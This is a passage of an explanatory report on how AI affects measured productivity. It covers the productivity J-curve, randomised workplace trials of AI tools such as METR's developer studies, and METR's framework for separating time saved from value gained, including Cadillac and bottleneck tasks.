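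A third method gave a productivity loss of about 44%. To separate the effect of AI from other differences between plants, McElheran and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that changes AI use but should affect productivity only through AI. Their instrument was plant managers' answers about what had held back AI. Plants whose managers did not name a lack of AI expertise had AI scores 0.08 of a standard deviation higher and value added per worker about 6% lower. The estimated loss is so large because the method attributes that whole 6% to a small difference in AI use.

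This method would also multiply any other difference between the two groups of plants by twelve. McElheran and colleagues checked for this. In workshops that make small custom orders, and in firms with a single plant, the managers' answers predicted neither AI use nor productivity, as expected if the answers mattered only through AI. Even so, the margin of error runs from a loss of 13% to one of 65%. The estimate also describes only the roughly 3% of plants whose AI use depended on having the skills available, and McElheran and colleagues do not regard it as typical. A forecaster who needs one number for the early loss should use 1–2%.

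The losses fell mainly on older businesses, with plants at least 25 years old doing much worse than younger ones. Firms that aimed to expand into new markets lost less. McElheran and colleagues found that plants using more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants dropped management practices that had worked well, such as having front-line workers review performance figures. The researchers calculate that dropping these practices explains about half of the older plants' loss, though the size of these effects depends on the same instrumental variable.

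The dip in the factories differs from the one in the worked example. The redesigning firm was as productive as ever, but the statistics understated its productivity. A plant that abandons good management practices becomes less productive, so a forecaster who added back "hidden investment" for it would be counting a loss as an asset. McElheran and colleagues attribute the early losses to costly adjustment as well as mismeasurement.

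The evidence for recovery is weaker than the evidence for the dip. Among firms still operating in 2021, those with an AI score one standard deviation higher in 2017 added 0.8% more jobs, 0.5% more revenue and 0.3% more revenue per worker over the next four years. The earlier comparison put the loss at 2.6% of sales and about 2% of productivity. The survivors had therefore regained less than a fifth of the lost sales and productivity, though this comparison is rough because the two sets of estimates use different controls. MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* describes the decline as temporary, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

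Younger firms did better. Based on the paper's coefficients, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% faster growth in revenue per worker over the four years for a brand-new firm, 1% for a five-year-old firm and 0.3% for a 25-year-old firm. McElheran and colleagues did not know exactly when each firm adopted AI, so they could not say when losses turn into gains. They also warn that their growth estimates are probably too favourable.

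It is unclear whether generative AI will follow the same path. A chatbot subscription doesn't require new robots or a stockpile of half-finished goods, which suggests a shallower dip. But a firm that only buys subscriptions has not redesigned its work, so the J-curve is no reason to expect its productivity to surge later.

### Telling an investment from a waste of money

Suppose the firm in the worked example had redesigned its work around a tool that turned out to be useless. Its first two years would look the same, with 90 units from 100 hours. An outsider couldn't tell the difference until year 3, when output returned to 100 units instead of rising to 110.

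Some writers on AI nevertheless read weak early results as a sign of gains to come. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) places AI-assisted software development at the bottom of a J-curve, and holds that teams have adopted the tools but not yet the discipline of writing precise specifications and checking the results. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) says that the returns on AI exist but are delayed, and calls this a "definitive answer" to people who ask where they are. Both could be right, but a forecaster needs to know what we would see if they were wrong, and four kinds of evidence would help.

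The most useful evidence is how firms' productivity varies with how long they have used AI. If the J-curve explanation is right, companies that adopted AI in 2023 should by now be ahead of similar companies that adopted it in 2025, and each year's adopters should overtake non-adopters after a similar delay. If the tools are useless, early adopters will have no such lead. The comparison has to include firms that closed or gave up on AI. If 100 firms adopt AI and half of them lose 10% of their productivity while the rest lose nothing, the average loss is 5%. If 30 of the losing firms then close, the average loss among the remaining 70 is 2.9%, and the group appears to be recovering although no firm has improved.

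The next check is spending on training and redesign, because the J-curve explanation depends on it. A firm with flat output and no reorganisation under way is not building hidden capital. Companies could record the hours their staff spend on this work, and surveys could collect those figures. If the explanation holds, the firms that spend most should have the deepest dips and later the largest gains. Spending alone proves little, since firms also reorganise around bad ideas, but a lack of spending would be strong evidence against a J-curve.

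Market values offer an earlier signal. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson suggest that a new technology does not yet qualify as general-purpose unless investment in it generates economically significant intangibles. For AI, the relevant market values are those of companies that use it, such as insurers and retailers, because makers of chips and models can profit from a spending boom even if their customers do not benefit. Share prices are a weaker test than the other two, because investors may share the optimism that the test is meant to check.

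Anyone who predicts delayed gains should say when they expect them. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* does this better than most. It assumes that a firm bears the costs in the first 12–18 months and that value emerges over 24–42 months. On that schedule, a company that adopted AI in January 2024 should show gains between January 2026 and July 2027. The paper assumes this window rather than estimating it, but the forecast can still be proved wrong. The same paper notes that the lag can last 20–30 years for major technologies. Someone who predicts gains within 42 months, sees none and then extends the lag to 30 years has made a new prediction and should admit that the first one failed.

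National statistics are poorly suited to any of these tests. They combine firms at every stage of adoption, so productivity losses at recent adopters can cancel out gains at earlier ones.

### Timing and true gains

Even a J-curve that passes these tests affects only the timing of gains in the statistics and can't create them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote in 2018 that if firms and investors value intangible assets correctly, the overstatements and understatements of the level of TFP must cancel out in expectation. The firm whose new process lasted two years had a perfect J-curve in its measured TFP but no true gain in efficiency.

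An optimist can fairly answer that firms would not have made these investments without the new technology, and that the investments raise output per hour. True TFP can also rise, for example when one company copies another's redesigned process without paying to develop it. But to estimate how large the gain will be, a forecaster still needs evidence about what AI does for people's work.

Suppose a forecaster concludes from such evidence that AI will raise true TFP by 0.5 points a year for a decade. Because of the J-curve, the measured gain might be 0.2 points a year in the first five years and 0.8 in the next five. Measured productivity may also take longer than ten years to catch up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that its official level was still well below the true one at the end of 2017, decades after companies began buying computers. If the payoff phase has already begun in the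 United States, as some economists argued in 2026, the same theory implies that official TFP growth there may now overstate true growth.

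## Experiments that give AI to some workers and not others

A randomised trial, in which a company randomly chooses which staff get an AI tool, provides the most direct evidence of how AI affects people's work. Its value to a forecaster depends on what the researchers counted, because a worker can submit more code without solving more problems. It also depends on the tool's age, because many of the best-known trials tested software from 2022 or 2023, which could do far less than the tools of 2026.

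Not everybody with access to a tool uses it, so researchers often report both the effect of having access and the effect of using the tool. If AI raises output by 20% for people who use it, and half of the staff with access do, then staff with access produce 10% more on average. Researchers can recover the 20% by dividing the 10% by one half, provided that access changes nothing for people who don't use the tool. A firm that buys licences for everyone should expect a 10% gain until more of its staff use the tool.

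### Issues resolved and code submitted

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. An AI tool monitored their chats and suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour, so each issue took about 13% less time. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%. The most skilled gained almost nothing, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

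The company introduced the tool in stages but not in random order, so Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond compared agents who already had it with agents who were still waiting. The 15% is too high if managers gave it first to teams that were already improving quickly, and too low if they started with teams that were falling behind. The number of resolved issues is harder to inflate than the number of chats, because a chat that doesn't solve the customer's problem isn't counted. The tool used an OpenAI model from before April 2023, when the first draft of the paper came out.

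Software companies often count pull requests, which are batches of code that developers submit for colleagues to check and add to a project. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined randomised trials of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The trials ran in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot was essentially an autocomplete tool that suggested code as a developer typed. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week. At Microsoft, where developers averaged fewer than one a week before the trial, a gain of that size is about one extra pull request a month.

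The results varied widely between companies. The first estimate in the table uses only the difference created by the lottery. The last column instead compares developers who had taken up Copilot with those who had not, regardless of the lottery result.

| Company | Effect on pull requests, from the lottery | Standard error (points) | Effect from comparing adopters with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% | 13 | +8% |
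| Accenture | +18% | 19 | +53% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | +54% | 43 | +2% |
| Combined | +26% | 10 | +6% |

The true effect probably lies within two standard errors of the combined estimate, or between 6% and 46%. Only the Microsoft result is clearly different from zero on its own, and it makes up almost two-thirds of the weight in the average. Accenture abandoned another trial after it laid off 42% of the participants. Cui and colleagues calculate that including that trial would lower the combined estimate to 21%.

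The last column shows how selection effects can distort studies of volunteers. Comparing adopters with non-adopters gave a much higher figure than the lottery at Accenture and a much lower one at Microsoft. The estimates are noisy, but a forecaster can't assume that such comparisons always overstate AI's effect.

Cui and colleagues looked for signs that developers were submitting worse code. Attempts to compile code succeeded 5.5% less often, which is within the margin of error. At Accenture alone they succeeded 17% less often, a drop too large to put down to chance, but at Microsoft reviewers approved pull requests about 10% more often. The 26% gain applies only to developers who used Copilot because their company offered it. At Microsoft, 8.5% of developers with access signed up in the first two weeks, and reminder emails raised that to 42.5%. At that level of use, the average gain across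 all developers with access would be about 11%.

By 2026, developers could hand whole jobs to agents, programs that edit files and run commands with little supervision. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines the introduction of two of them, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, at Microsoft between January and April 2026. Engineers who used either one in the second week of January then merged 24% more pull requests than expected, with an uncertainty range of about 14% to 34%. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is a gain over older AI tools, not over working by hand.

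Microsoft did not assign access at random this time. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated what the early users would have merged without the tools from the record of engineers who used neither. To check the method, they reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect, so the early users were not already pulling ahead that autumn. The 24% may still be too high, because the early users could have moved to busier projects in January or split their work into smaller pull requests.

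Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's output across weeks. Engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use them. An engineer on holiday uses no tools and merges nothing, so part of that gap is probably the difference between busy and quiet weeks. The three researchers acknowledge that they work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of Copilot. Their best evidence against a novelty effect is that the gain lasted. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, and the drop was within the margin of error. An earlier study they cite found that gains from Cursor, an AI code editor, had disappeared by the third month.

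### Work that someone graded

Counting finished tasks doesn't measure changes in quality, so some researchers also ask experts to mark the work. The best-known example is a 2023 trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that resembled ordinary consulting work, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks than those without AI, worked 25% faster and got higher marks. On a task the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without AI.

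GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models do well on many tasks that it failed. The design still matters for forecasters, because researchers who test only tasks that AI does well will overstate its effect on a job that also includes tasks it does badly.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had more than 500 managers, consultants and data analysts do tasks that took about 26 minutes, either without AI or with one of 13 models. Experienced people from the same professions marked the results out of seven. AI raised the average mark from 3.3 to 3.9, which was still below the 5 that participants needed to earn a bonus.

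Most of the improvement came from writing and analysis, where AI added 0.8 to the average mark. On tasks with several steps in other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was 0.3 and could have been due to chance. Participants had only a chat window, so the trial is a poor test of agents that can operate the software themselves. Merali recruited most participants on a website for paid research volunteers. If some people in the group without AI secretly used a chatbot, the true benefit is larger than the trial found.

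Scores for people's current work don't show whether they are learning the skills they will need later. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. The programmers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance. In a quiz immediately afterwards, they scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others.

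Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, by contrast, found signs that workers learned from an AI tool. During outages, support agents were still more productive than before they got the tool, and the improvement was larger for those who had used it longer and followed its suggestions closely. The tasks may explain the difference. A support agent sees good replies to similar questions every day and can copy them, whereas a programmer who asks an assistant for working code can skip the work that would teach them the library. A trial that lasts a few hours will overstate the long-run gain for the programmer and understate it for the agent.

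### What customers and patients got

In an experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, an AI assistant looked impressive or nearly useless depending on the measure. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 support agents, chosen at random, for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents used its suggestions in about a fifth of their chats.

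Using the assistant cut the time to identify the problem by 28%. But identifying the problem took only about 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes, and the whole chat became 4% shorter. Averaged over all the agents with access, including those who ignored the assistant, chats became 1.1% shorter, or about five seconds. Agents typically handled two or three chats at once, so shortening a chat by five seconds saved less than five seconds of work. The 28% figure is accurate, but it could lead a company to expect much larger time savings than it would get.

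Customers of the agents with AI access gave slightly higher ratings, by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. They came back with the same problem within three days of nearly two in five chats, the same rate as for agents without access. Customers evidently liked the service better, which has some value, but the agents didn't fix more problems.

The agents with the highest customer ratings before the trial did worse with the assistant, as their ratings fell and more of their customers came back. Ni and colleagues found that these agents spent longer in other chats before returning to the customer, and suspect that the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well. Everyone in the trial had less than a year in the job. If newer agents gain more from AI, as they did in the software company's call centres, the average gain across all of Alibaba's agents would be smaller than in the trial.

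Sales are closer to what firms care about. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomised experiments with millions of users and products on an online retail platform. The effect on sales ranged from nothing detectable to 16.3%, depending on how much AI added to what the platform already did. More visitors bought something, but the average order did not grow. The experiments were short, and they can't show whether the extra purchases were new spending or spending moved from other shops.

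Profit is even harder to raise. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly chose some of several hundred Kenyan small-business owners to receive a GPT-4 adviser. They could not distinguish the average effect on revenue and profit from zero. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained just over 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

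The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice but, according to Otis and colleagues, differed in which advice they chose and how they used it. In the software company's call centres, AI had helped the weakest workers most. A support agent with a standard problem can send a good suggestion as it stands, but a shop owner has to judge which of several plausible ideas suits the shop. If the owners split evenly between the two groups, the average gain would be 3.5%. A small business's income varies so much from month to month that a trial of this size could easily miss a gain that small, so the lack of a detectable effect doesn't mean there was none.

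In the Swedish breast-screening trial by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists with AI found more cancers in fewer readings. The trial avoids several of these problems. Radiologists can't raise their count of cancers by splitting one into two, as programmers can with pull requests. The trial also randomised patients, so radiologists could not keep out the cases they most wanted to read with AI. The software was a specialised image reader, not a chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about office work. It will also take years to learn whether finding more cancers led to fewer deaths.

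### Experienced programmers who were slower with AI

In early 2025, METR tried to measure time in a way that extra output could not distort. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 programmers who maintain open-source projects averaging more than a million lines of code. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

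Each programmer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Becker and colleagues then flipped a simulated coin for each job to decide whether the programmer could use AI. Because the programmers listed the jobs before the coin flip, they could not look more productive by splitting them up afterwards. The programmers, who earned $150 an hour for taking part, completed 246 jobs of about two hours each and reported how long they had spent. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time.

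The jobs took 19% longer with AI. METR later gave the margin of error as 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown may have been slight or large. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. For a job that takes an hour by hand, that means they forecast 46 minutes with AI and later estimated 48, but the job took 71. Economists and machine-learning experts had forecast cuts of 39% and 38%.

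The programmers forecast the time for individual jobs fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed. Some told Becker and colleagues that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter.

Screen recordings suggest some reasons for the slowdown. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and doing nothing on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast the work would take, so counting lines would have suggested a large productivity gain even though the group had slowed down.

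Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found support for five. The programmers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the code, and the programmers were too optimistic about when it would help. All five apply more to this setting than to a beginner's small new project, where AI might have saved a lot of time.

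Another possible criticism is that only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, but previous users slowed down by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. Programmers who relied heavily on AI may have been less willing to join a trial that took it away for half their tasks, which would bias the result against AI.

### Why METR could not repeat the trial

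METR started again in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It recruited 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, and METR does not consider either estimate a reliable measure of how much AI was helping these programmers.

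More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Microsoft had a milder version of this problem in April 2023, when it ended its Copilot trial early because developers in the control group wanted access.

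These refusals make the trial underestimate how much time AI saves, and programmers hold back more jobs as AI gets better at them. In a made-up example, a programmer has 100 jobs that each take an hour by hand. AI cuts the time by 60% on 30 of them and by 5% on the other 70, so the true average saving is 21.5%. If the programmer holds back half of the 30, the trial shows a saving of about 15%. If the programmer holds back all 30, it shows 5%.

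Other problems pushed the same way or in no clear direction:

- METR paid $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate, which probably put off more of the people who disliked working without AI.
- Some programmers failed to finish jobs after the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished jobs were the hardest ones, the remaining jobs made working by hand look too fast.
- Programmers often did something else while an agent worked, and then found it hard to say how long the original job had taken. This could distort the result in either direction.
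- Some chose different kinds of jobs because they had AI, so the time saved may overstate the value gained.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves. It adds that the bias is limited because the refusals involved a minority of programmers and jobs. TFD (2026) tried to estimate the size of the bias from METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI cut the time jobs took by 6% over the whole sample, and by 12% where programmers had forecast that it would save at least an hour. The programmer who gained most saved an estimated 25%.

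TFD then made assumptions that deliberately favour AI: that half of all the jobs and programmers were missing from the trial, and that they resembled the most favourable cases in the data. This gives a saving of about 20%. The true saving could still be higher, because nobody knows how much time AI saves on jobs that never entered the trial. If AI cut one of those jobs from 20 hours to two, it would save 90% of the time, though some of those jobs may not have been worth 20 hours to anyone.

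One alternative is to give everyone the same tasks, so that nobody can hold any back. The design-software company Figma did this to test its own AI tool. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) had 50 designers and 50 product managers edit a social media app to match a picture, half of them with the tool. Among those who finished, people with the tool took about 20% less time. Most of that saving came from the product managers, and the designers alone showed no clear gain overall.

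The 20% figure leaves out people who gave up. It is too high if more people gave up with the AI tool than without it, and too low if fewer did. Participants also started from a finished picture of what to make, whereas working designers have to decide that themselves, so the saving on editing alone overstates the saving on the whole job. All four researchers work for Figma.

METR is also considering fixed tasks, shorter trials at higher pay, and questionnaires, the last of which it used in 2026. All of these have drawbacks. For example, fixed tasks are less realistic, and questionnaires rely on the same kind of judgement that misled the programmers in 2025.

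### How fast the results go out of date

Merali tested models of different ages and found that participants took about 8% less time for each year later that a model came out. At that rate, someone who repeated a 2023 trial with models from three years later should expect the work to take about 22% less time than it did with the 2023 models.

METR's two trials point to faster change. Its programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it in the first trial, but 18% less time in the second. That would mean a job done with AI took about 31% less time than it had less than a year earlier. The comparison is shaky because only 10 of the 16 programmers came back and both results have wide margins of error. But programmers' tools may really have improved faster, since many programmers had moved on to agents by late 2025, while Merali's participants used chatbots.

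A forecaster who uses either rate to update an old trial should raise the estimate of speed but not the estimate of quality. In Merali's tests, newer models produced better work on their own, but people using them did not hand in better work than people using older ones. Merali suggests that these people stopped once the result was good enough.

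## Why time saved on tasks differs from value gained

People change what they work on once a tool makes some tasks cheap, as some programmers in METR's late-2025 trial did. To separate the time saved from the value gained, METR proposed three kinds of uplift in 2026:

- **Uplift on old tasks** is how many times longer the tasks of a typical day before AI take without AI than with it.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is the same ratio for the tasks of a typical day after AI, including any that people do only because they have it.
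- **Uplift in value** is how many times more valuable a day's work becomes once people have rearranged their time.

METR expects uplift in value to be at least as large as uplift on old tasks and no larger than uplift on new tasks.

### An engineer's eight hours

METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests. Each takes an hour, and before AI the engineer finishes four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, but now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

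The work that filled an eight-hour day before AI would take six hours with it, so uplift on old tasks is 33%. The work that fills an eight-hour day now would have taken 12 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 50%.

To value a mix of documents and pull requests, METR multiplies the number of documents by the number of pull requests and takes the square root. Under this rule, doubling both doubles the value, doubling only one raises it by 41%, and a day without documents is worth nothing. The old day scores 4 and the new one about 5.7, a 41% uplift in value.

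The three figures move further apart as AI gets faster. In METR's more extreme case, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. Before AI, the engineer's four hours of coding produce 0.8 of a pull request. The last row of the table extends the example to a twentyfold speed-up.

| Speed-up on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
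| 2x | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| 5x | 67% | 124% | 200% |
| 20x | 90% | 347% | 950% |

The ranking follows from what the engineer could have done but didn't. In the twofold case, the engineer could use the two saved hours to make more of everything in the old proportions, raising the value of the day by 33%. If they prefer a different mix, it must be worth at least that much. The upper limit comes from the fact that the new mix would have taken 12 hours before AI, so in eight hours the engineer could have made two-thirds of it. They chose four of each instead, so the old day was worth at least two-thirds of the new one, and the new day is worth at most 50% more.

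Economists make the same argument about inflation. A price index based on what people used to buy overstates the rise in their cost of living, because people switch to whatever has become relatively cheap.

The uplift in value depends on how well one kind of work can replace another. If every pull request needs its own document, the engineer ends up with five and a third of each, and all three figures are 33%. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, the philosopher Toby Ord criticised METR's economists for their assumptions about value, and they replied that their main conclusion holds under broader ones. That seems right for the ranking. But the 41% and 124% figures come from the square-root rule, so a forecaster should not apply them to real jobs.

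### Cadillac tasks

Uplift on new tasks overstates uplift in value most when people spend their time on Cadillac tasks, METR's term for tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the mathematical companion to METR's note, gives an example from one co-author's life. He began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Going from months to minutes per app feels like a huge gain, but the apps can't have been worth much to him, because he had built almost none before, even after earlier AI tools had cut the time needed.

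METR (2026), in a survey of technical workers, gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. AI doesn't change the other 36 hours of work. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 3.9x. If the website is worth as much to the academic as six hours of ordinary work, the week is worth 42 ordinary hours instead of 40, and uplift in value is 5%.

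Programmers seem to often use AI for tasks they would otherwise not have done. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude, the company's AI, would not have happened without it. Their examples included data dashboards, documentation and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand.

METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven of its staff working with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model was used to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work by hand, and its estimates were between 1.5 and 13 times as long as the staff had spent. One person reviewed eight of their pull requests and judged that they would not have done three and a half of them without AI. Those made up about 47% of the estimated time by hand. If that work was worthless, a fourfold time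 saving would amount to roughly a twofold gain in value. METR treats its estimates as a soft upper bound, partly for this reason and partly because the language model's estimates were usually longer than people's.

Epoch AI, a research group, used a similar method on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 8% of the days that core contributors worked on Codex in the second quarter of 2026, they produced code that would have taken one engineer more than 24 hours to write by hand, up from 2% a year earlier. Without AI, an engineer would have built less or built something different, so Epoch AI also treats its figures as an upper bound on time saved.

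Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times as productive while GDP growth stays modest. METR's survey partly supports this. Between February and April 2026, its 349 respondents reported a median speed gain of 3x but median value gains of only 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. METR had expected a wider gap. Even the lower figures are large compared with what most randomised trials have found, so Cadillac tasks can't be the whole explanation. Newer tools may account for some of the rest, and so may the sample, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

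A researcher can keep Cadillac tasks out of a study by choosing the task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that further trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. Because the pilot compares two AI models, it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. It also doesn't measure how often researchers need to speed up such a program or what the improvement is worth to them.

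### Bottleneck tasks

Bottleneck tasks are those that AI does not speed up. They limit the gain to a whole job, however fast AI does the rest. If AI makes a share p of the job s times faster, then:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose a consultant spends ten hours on a report, six drafting it and four interviewing the client and agreeing the conclusions. If AI makes drafting five times faster, the six hours become 1.2 and the report takes 5.2 hours, a speed-up of 1.9x. Even if AI drafted instantly, the report would still take four hours, so the speed-up can't exceed 2.5x. Extending the fivefold speed-up to two of the four remaining hours would help more, cutting the total to 3.6 hours, a speed-up of 2.8x.

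The share p has to come from the job as it was before AI. In a METR example, a researcher spends four hours coding with Claude Code, four times faster than by hand, and four hours in meetings. METR puts the total uplift at 2.5x, because the day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI. This is the uplift on new tasks for someone who spends half the day coding now. Putting p = 0.5 into the formula gives 1.6x, which is the uplift on old tasks for someone who spent half the day coding before AI. Surveys of current AI use usually record the present split, so a forecaster who puts it straight into the formula will get the wrong answer.

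AI speeds up only a small part of many jobs. In Suh and Oh's Korean survey, about 70% of the time a worker saved came from a single task.

Researchers disagree about how much bottlenecks limit a whole economy. Under METR's square-root rule, more pull requests can always make up for a shortage of documents. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) instead treat every task as a "weak link", so total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very fast while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

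Jones and Tonetti support the assumption with history. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but the machines had kept improving, 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. As with the consultant's report, the gain came mostly from speeding up more of the work. Their estimate depends on a record of which tasks businesses automated each year, which they got by asking ChatGPT, a method they themselves call a "heroic measurement".

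AI can also create bottlenecks, because somebody has to write the instructions, wait for the result and check it. An AI's time horizon is the length of task at which it fails half the time. METR (2026) notes that if the time horizon doubles, people may step in half as often, but the failures are likely to be more complicated and each one may take longer to fix. METR adds that some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. A forecaster who assumes that AI speeds up every part of a job it can attempt will therefore overestimate the overall speed-up.

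### When people misjudge their own speed-up

METR's ranking assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time to get the most value. METR's first trial is a reason to doubt this, because AI slowed the programmers down but they believed it had made them faster.

Suppose the engineer with the eight-hour day makes the same mistake. A pull request takes an hour by hand and 1.2 hours with AI, but the engineer thinks AI is quicker and moves two hours from documents to pull requests. The day now produces two documents and five pull requests. The old day's work would take 8.8 hours with AI, so uplift on old tasks is −9%. The new day's work would have taken seven hours by hand, so uplift on new tasks is −13%, which reverses the ranking. Uplift in value is lower still, at −21%, because the engineer now writes half as many documents.

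People may also accept a slow month while they learn to use a coding agent. A measurement taken during that month will underestimate the eventual gain, as in the early phase of a J-curve, when productivity dips before it rises.

Measured gains also depend on employers' targets. If a company rewards the number of documents produced, its staff will write documents whether or not anybody needs them. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, point out that an organisation can record large gains simply because its targets are things AI produces easily, while one that values other kinds of work sees little benefit.

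Cunningham and Whitfill also assume that a person who makes twice as much of everything creates twice the value. This assumption doesn't fit a legal department whose company signs 50 contracts a year. If AI lets the lawyers draft 100, the company gains nothing from the extra 50, so uplift in value to the company can fall below uplift on old tasks.

### Where the saved time goes

The lawyers might instead go home early or take longer breaks. In one version of their model, Cunningham and Whitfill treat leisure as another use of time, so a worker who relaxes more is better off by their definition of value, though the employer isn't. The share of work time spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points among AI users in the Korean survey. Users who saved more time reported a bigger improvement in job satisfaction, even when Suh and Oh compared people whose output had changed by the same amount.

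Checking AI output takes up some of the time it saves. Most of Anthropic's staff said they spent less time on the kinds of work they did with Claude, but some spent a lot more because they had to fix Claude's code and understand code they had not written. A few chose to spend longer, for example to test their code more thoroughly or to persist with problems they would once have abandoned. Anthropic could not tell from its survey what people did with the time they saved.

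Colleagues may also lose time. Suppose AI saves an engineer 20 minutes on a project update but makes it longer, and ten colleagues each need three more minutes to read it. The team loses ten minutes overall, but a survey of only the writer would record a 20-minute saving. Complaints about colleagues' low-quality AI work suggest that this problem is real. AI can also reduce interruptions. Staff at Anthropic now take many questions to Claude before asking colleagues, though some miss the collaboration and have fewer chances to mentor junior staff.

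### Valuable work that used to cost too much

Work that people do only because of AI can still be valuable. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing* argues that the additional 27% of work at Anthropic had always been valuable and had gone undone only because it took too long.

The time saved on the academic's website doesn't determine how much value the academic gained. The academic chose not to spend 120 hours on it before AI, which shows only that it was worth less than 120 hours of other work. It might have been worth six hours or 100, and the time saved would be the same. If it was worth 100, the value of the week rises from 40 ordinary hours to 136, an uplift of 3.4x, which is close to the 3.9x that looked inflated.

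AI can make new work possible as well as speed up existing work. An Anthropic engineer who normally works on backend software built a complicated user interface with Claude and said they could not have done it otherwise, so it makes little sense to ask how many hours it would have taken by hand. A study of time saved has to invent a number for such work or leave it out and possibly understate the gain in value. METR acknowledges that speed measures can miss higher-value work that AI makes possible.

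Asking about value directly avoids the problem, but the answers are hard to verify. In a survey, METR asked questions about value, such as how many months people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more of these questions. METR could look at published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

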